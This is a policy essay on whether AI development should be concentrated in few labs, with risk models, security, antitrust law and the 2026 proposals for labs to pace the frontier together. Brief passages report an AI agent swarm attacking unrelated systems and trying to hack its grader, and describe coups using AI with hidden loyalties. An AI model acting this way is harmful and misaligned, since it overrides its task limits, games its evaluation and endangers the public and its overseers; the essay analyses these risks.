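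Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares merging labs with regulating them. In his example, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent with three racing labs, 53 percent with two and 81 percent with four or five. He took the 75 percent from a forecasting group's scenario, so these are not estimates of the real danger. If a common rule held all three labs to the pace that is best for them jointly, the probability would drop to 6 percent. The labs would also slow to that pace if each published its capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead, though in practice labs publish later and less completely. In this model, changing the labs' incentives reduces the risk far more than removing one lab.

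Competition can also reward safety. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that rivals have reason to scrutinize each other's systems and to publish safety work to look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) expects this to work for many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality, but argues that AI companies neglect research on catastrophic risks. This is plausible because customers notice when a chatbot gives them false information, but can't easily judge a safeguard against something that has never happened.

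### Many chances of error

Developers who felt no pressure from each other could still make mistakes. If each of n developers has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5 percent, this probability is 14 percent for 3 developers and 64 percent for 20.

In the forum discussion of *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, one commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains safe and unsafe systems. The commenter wanted as few draws as possible because they thought attacking humanity is easier than defending it, so an unsafe system would do more harm than a safe one would do good. A defender of multiple projects replied that one responsible lab could find a way to make AI safe and share it, or produce evidence of danger that everyone would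 have to take seriously. On that view, more developers also bring more chances of success. The defender still thought two projects were probably better than six.

The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption that developers fail independently. If all developers relied on the same flawed method and failed together, the overall risk would be 5 percent however many there were. If about half of each developer's 5 percent risk came from a flaw they all shared, the overall risk would be about 10 percent for 3 developers and 42 percent for 20. AI models seem to share many weaknesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such findings depend on how much agreement one would expect anyway, since some questions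 are hard for every model. Forecasting errors also differ greatly from catastrophic failures, which may not be correlated to the same degree.

When firms' technologies are similar, there are fewer independent chances of disaster, but the race to release them gets worse. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that decide when to release a technology that might be unsafe. The more alike the technologies are, the more likely the firms are to release them too early, because if one firm's product is safe, its rival's probably is too, which makes getting to market first more valuable.

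The value of p can also change with n. Racing would raise it as the number of developers grew. On the other hand, many of the 20 developers might have models too weak to cause a catastrophe, and 20 developers with a risk of 0.77 percent each would be about as dangerous as 3 with a risk of 5 percent each. A single project with a 15 percent risk would be more dangerous than those 3. The argument for few developers therefore requires some assurance that the remaining developers would be at least as careful as the companies they replaced.

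### Inspection, security and agreement

A regulator can get to know three companies much better than thirty. Agreements between developers should also be easier, because 3 developers make only 3 pairs that have to trust each other, while 20 make 190. Having few developers would help any plan for the leading labs to slow down together, such as the one proposed in September 2026. But larger groups can coordinate too, as the 365 hardwood companies in the 1921 case did by sending their figures to a central office.

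Inspection can increase the risk of disaster if rivals see the results. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, the risk with two bitter rivals is 50 percent when they know nothing about anyone's capability and 67 percent when they know everyone's. An inspector would do better to tell the public about a lab's precautions than to tell competitors how far ahead the lab is.

Theft is a stronger reason to want few developers. Someone who wants a dangerous model needs to break into only one of the labs that have it. If a thief tries three labs and has an independent 30 percent chance of success at each, the chance of at least one theft is 66 percent. A single project could also spend more on security than any one company and get more help from the government. But Forethought considers the overall effect unclear, because a single project would attract earlier and more serious attacks. A very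 large project would also have more people and buildings to protect. Governments could instead require strict security at several companies without merging them. A merger seems more likely to keep models away from ordinary criminals than from China, which would have the resources for a determined attack and an even stronger reason to try.

### Power in few hands

The main objection to having few developers is political. Forethought's 2024 essay examines the extreme case, in which the United States merges its AGI projects or closes all but one. This would mostly end racing among American companies, but its effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American computing power might create a lead long enough to allow a pause, but China might pool its own in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American project.

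The project would also have no domestic rival with the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and it would work closely with the government. A charter could require it to share its models and submit to outside checks, but the people in charge could ignore those requirements once they had enough power. Brandeis objected on similar grounds to leaving the trusts intact and relying on officials to control them.

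Forethought concludes, very tentatively, that a single project would probably do more harm than good. That judgment rests partly on the authors' view that the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10 percent. Someone who put it at 50 percent could accept nearly everything else in the essay and still conclude that a single project would do more good than harm. The design of the project matters too. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes a tentative case for developing AGI through a project shared among countries.

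Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group could use its control of AI to take over a country. Coups normally need many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. Leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders themselves. Developers could also build hidden loyalties into systems that the army or government later adopts. A few people could also keep exclusive access to AI that outperforms any human at strategy, weapons design or hacking. Forethought expects the most likely plotters to be the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A company could take part without seizing power itself, by providing its systems to a president who wanted to stay in office.

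Having more AI developers would make some coups harder. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their most capable systems with several outside parties, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. A second supplier would help most against a plot inside one company, because the rival would have the skill to find a hidden loyalty in that company's AI and a commercial reason to report it. It wouldn't prevent a coup by a president who controlled both suppliers.

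Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, would probably survive any consolidation, shares part of this worry. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls the companies of the Gilded Age and the East India Company, which captured states or took on the powers of one. He worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He proposes that governments and companies check each other, and that AI companies divide power internally more than businesses usually do. Anthropic has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to hold it to its mission, but neither the trust nor Amodei's proposals limit how large an AI company can become.

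### Shared flaws and outside checks

Relying on a few models also creates technical dangers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that if hospitals, banks and other critical services all use the same few models, a fault in one model could disrupt many of them at once. With 20 suppliers, each fault would affect fewer customers, though there would probably be more faults. Having more suppliers is therefore better if society can survive and repair the failures, but worse if a single failure anywhere could be fatal, as the calculation with 20 developers assumes. And if models do share most of their errors, buying from several suppliers gives less protection than it seems to.

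Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case against restriction in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think policies that keep powerful AI in few hands would be hard to enforce and would make society fragile by concentrating power and creating single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it. Much of the defense against misuse would then be outside the AI model. Email filters, for example, can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them.

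Resilience also depends on outsiders being able to study AI systems. Researchers can examine an open-weight model without its developer's permission, but a company that keeps its weights private decides what they can see. A weakness of relying on resilience is that societies usually learn to defend themselves by suffering attacks first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Their argument is much less persuasive for a threat like an engineered pandemic, where the first failure could kill millions and attackers may have a lasting advantage over defenders.

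### Safety rules as a barrier to entry

Safety rules could reduce the number of labs even if nobody intended them to. In his June essay, Amodei argues that AI has outgrown the laws he previously supported, which mainly require developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. He now wants the United States to treat the most advanced models somewhat as it treats aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other dangers grow faster. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk in any of those areas.

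The testers could be a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models against theft. An established lab can spread these costs over billions of dollars in sales, and a delayed release would hurt it less than it would hurt a company waiting for its first revenue.

Critics had already accused Anthropic of seeking this kind of advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said that the company was using fear to pursue regulatory capture and was damaging startups. The next month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Anthropic was scaring people to get open models regulated out of existence.

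A company's support for regulation is weak evidence of its motives. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who helped develop the 2026 model with a fixed pool of resources, suggests in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a lab may want industry-wide rules because they would let it spend more on safety without losing ground to its rivals. But a lab that wanted to keep newcomers out would ask for many of the same rules. It is more useful to look at whom a proposal covers, who designs the tests and whether a rejected developer can appeal. Amodei's proposal calls for safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, which would matter a great deal to a challenger whose competitors had better connections in Washington.

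Such rules can also exempt small developers. Amodei's compute threshold would exempt companies that build applications on other people's models and most companies that train modest models. California's SB 53, a disclosure law that Anthropic supported, imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A startup trying to match the leading models would still have to pass Amodei's tests, but by then it would have spent so much on chips that testing would probably not be its largest obstacle.

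The exemption becomes harder to defend as training gets cheaper. If Goldstein and Salib are right that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves about every eight months, then within a few years a model as capable as one that needs testing today will fall below a fixed threshold, though it will be just as dangerous. Regulators could lower the threshold to keep such models covered, but the rule would then cover the small developers it was meant to exempt.

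## Whether AI companies may agree to slow down together

AI companies could also agree to slow down without waiting for regulation. No company would then fall behind by taking more care. But the agreement would commit rivals to improving their products more slowly than they could, and antitrust law is especially strict about agreements of that kind. In September 2026, the leading American labs began publicly discussing such an agreement.

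### The September proposal

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on threats to human survival, published an open letter asking every AI lab to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the AI policy researcher Nicholas Felstead argues that this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. By June 2026 Anthropic had said publicly that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it.

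Dario Amodei set out a plan on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), prompted by two developments. First, since roughly the summer, AI had been speeding up the work of building better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

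Amodei's plan had three steps. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they could check whether the lab kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but Amodei thought even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

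He acknowledged that parts of the second step were legally difficult. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wrote that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which would let competitors make agreements that the law otherwise forbids. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

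### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in federal court in Northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* identifies them as AI users in Florida and California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and treble damages, which are three times any loss they can prove.

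The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, rather than the internal emails or cooperative witness that lawyers in conspiracy cases usually look for. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's answer as the acceptance. They argue that the companies showed they knew they were coordinating by asking for a waiver, and showed intent by going ahead without one. They do not claim that the safety fears are fake, and they probably don't need to, because a sincere motive doesn't make an unlawful agreement lawful.

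The case has weaknesses. Publicly supporting a slower pace is different from agreeing how far to slow down, or for how long. Lehane's statement is better evidence that the companies were in contact, but they could have spent those weeks comparing safety tests. The request for a waiver is probably lawful in itself, because the Supreme Court held in a 1961 dispute between railroads and truckers that companies may lobby together for a law that restrains competition. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something, which is hard while the companies keep releasing better models. But openness alone won't protect the defendants, just as it didn't protect the hardwood mills in 1921, though Brandeis thought it should count in the mills' favor. No ruling in the case had been reported by early December.

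### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal "per se", meaning that a court condemns them without hearing any justification. These include price fixing and agreements to limit output, because both are so likely to harm competition. Felstead thinks a court could also treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

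Courts do not always treat agreements to limit output as automatically illegal. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's condemnation of output limits in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), but the Court applied the rule of reason in that case because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. It still struck down the limits, which applied to televised college football. AI labs would struggle to use this exception, since each can sell a model without its rivals' cooperation. A 1969 case is closer to their situation. The Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled without a trial. Officials have thus treated an agreement to slow research as a violation before, although the carmakers were allegedly delaying equipment that would have reduced harm, while the labs want to delay products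 they consider dangerous.

A lab that persuaded a court to apply the rule of reason would still face *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would make engineering worse and more dangerous. The Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A defendant can argue that an agreement helps competition, but cannot make the usual safety argument for a pause, that competition is too dangerous for the industry.

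Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient with AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the labs. But a badly designed bridge also endangers people who never hired the engineer, so the risks differ mainly in scale. Few companies would want to test the question in court, because they would have to expect years of litigation, with treble damages, class actions and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

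### Three ways to pause

Felstead compares the legal risks using a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other labs, once notified, stop developing similar models. Work resumes after an investigation of the danger, once the models meet set safety thresholds. The legal risk depends mainly on what the companies commit to.

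A lab that decides on its own to slow down faces little legal risk, because section 1 applies only to agreements. Anthropic acted alone in November when it delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. In the passage of his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei bases the delay on Anthropic's own standards and does not make it conditional on rivals doing the same.

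Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay puts Anthropic at a real disadvantage, but it may do little to postpone the date when somebody builds a dangerous model, because its rivals can keep working. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view from June that a pause by one lab would change which lab leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. A main purpose of the delay is to improve security for Anthropic's own model, which is useful whatever its rivals do.

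In the second design, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells labs when to pause. This arrangement is easier to defend because the labs make no direct promises to each other. But one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's product, and a court might see the auditor as the center of a single agreement, much as the central office was for the hardwood mills.

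The third design, a binding pact, carries the most legal risk. Because the labs promise each other to stop, the pact looks like a plain agreement to limit output. A lab will stop only if it knows what its rivals have promised, hears promptly when a model fails, can check that the others have stopped, and expects cheaters to be punished. A price-fixing cartel needs the same things. The pact would also be the easiest to prove. Plaintiffs often have to infer an agreement from similar behavior, but here they could produce the written terms, the notices and the inspection reports.

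### The labs' motives

Doctorow argues in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026) that the labs have a commercial reason to want a pact to slow down. Customers can easily switch chatbots, so each new model forces every other lab to spend heavily on a better one. He believes that the labs lose money on every customer and can stop only by promising not to compete. Antitrust law forbids that promise, and Chinese open-weight models, by his account only four months behind, would keep improving if the Americans slowed down. The companies could use warnings about superintelligence to win both an antitrust exemption and a ban on their Chinese rivals. He also recalls that large technology companies once secretly agreed not to recruit each other's engineers.

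His claim about losses is open to doubt. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row by September, though Doctorow says that claims of profit in the industry depend on unusual accounting. A lab may also lose money overall without losing it on each customer, because it can earn money on its existing models and spend more than that on the next ones.

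Doctorow's argument doesn't really depend on the labs being unprofitable, since profitable companies like weak competition too. It also doesn't show that the danger is invented. AI agents attacked outside systems in 2026, and a company can fear both its products and its competitors.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse. They instead propose a structure for safety talks to use until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than one would expect from the debate over an exemption. If they are right, companies may not need an exemption to discuss testing methods or security. A limit on how fast they improve their models, which is part of Amodei's second step, is much harder to fit within existing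 law.

The scope of the request is disputed. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for some conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. In business slang, a moat is anything that protects a company from challengers. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, had raised a similar objection on September 15. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he said companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry", and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

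A slowdown protects the leading companies only if other rules hold back their challengers, because newcomers and Chinese labs could otherwise use the time to catch up. Ferguson was therefore right to focus on the combination of a slowdown and such rules. But a pause meant for safety needs these rules too. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. One way to limit the commercial benefit to the leading companies would be to restrict only models more capable than the best existing ones, which would leave newcomers free to catch up.

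### Who would enforce a slowdown

Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. He argues that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and asks why the industry should set its own pace at all. His best criticism is of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn far less will eventually apply for those jobs, and those who earn as much may depend on money from Anthropic's own backers. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron before its collapse. A pause run by a common auditor has the same problem, since an auditor the labs can dismiss will find it hard to stop them.

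Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay calls on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, and the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists such evaluators among five principles for legislation.

The law professor Zephyr Teachout would rely more on laws that already exist. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that the threat of lawsuits deters companies from building dangerous products, and that investors avoid products with large liabilities. Lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She wants stronger rights for injured people and whistleblowers to sue, and many separate enforcers, so that a company that captured one federal agency would still face the states. Labs can share safety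 information without colluding, she writes, while a cartel would escape the usual pressure of liability. For example, a lab accused of negligence might point to the agreed industry standard as proof that it had been careful.

Her point about many enforcers is persuasive, but the same enforcers make a lab's lawyers nervous about a pause. Her confidence in investors has looked less justified since November, when they bought shares in Anthropic's record public offering two months after its chief executive warned of catastrophic damage. Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for the harm and the lawsuits would come too late to prevent it.

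Amodei effectively answers Teachout in his November essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that new regulation should not weaken existing liability, that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. But Amodei says liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz agrees, though he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Amodei and Teachout are closer on liability than her attack on the industry suggests, but they still disagree about whether competitors should coordinate their pace.

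### Permission, guidance or a legal duty

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Commitments like these carry less antitrust risk than a pause because they don't require companies to do less work. For the same reason, they may not slow any company down.

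Antitrust officials have not ruled out every form of cooperation. In Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether such collaborations were a problem. The Justice Department and the FTC had already opened a public inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors. Felstead had suggested such guidance in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (March 2026). He wants it to explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. He opposes a general exemption and wants any permission to carry conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. Guidance would help companies predict what the agencies will do, but it couldn't stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing.

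For that reason, Felstead considers an act of Congress the cleanest solution. If a statute required developers to stop when their models crossed a defined capability threshold, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. The statute would also bind companies that had never joined the talks, and elected officials would decide what triggers a pause. Incumbents would still lobby over the threshold, as they would over mandatory testing.

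Amodei moved partway toward this in November. His principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a broader principle on the pace of frontier development. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so his law would probably slow the labs in situations where Felstead's would make them stop. In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a statute. Lotz reported that calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington by the end of November, but Amodei described his proposal as an early outline.
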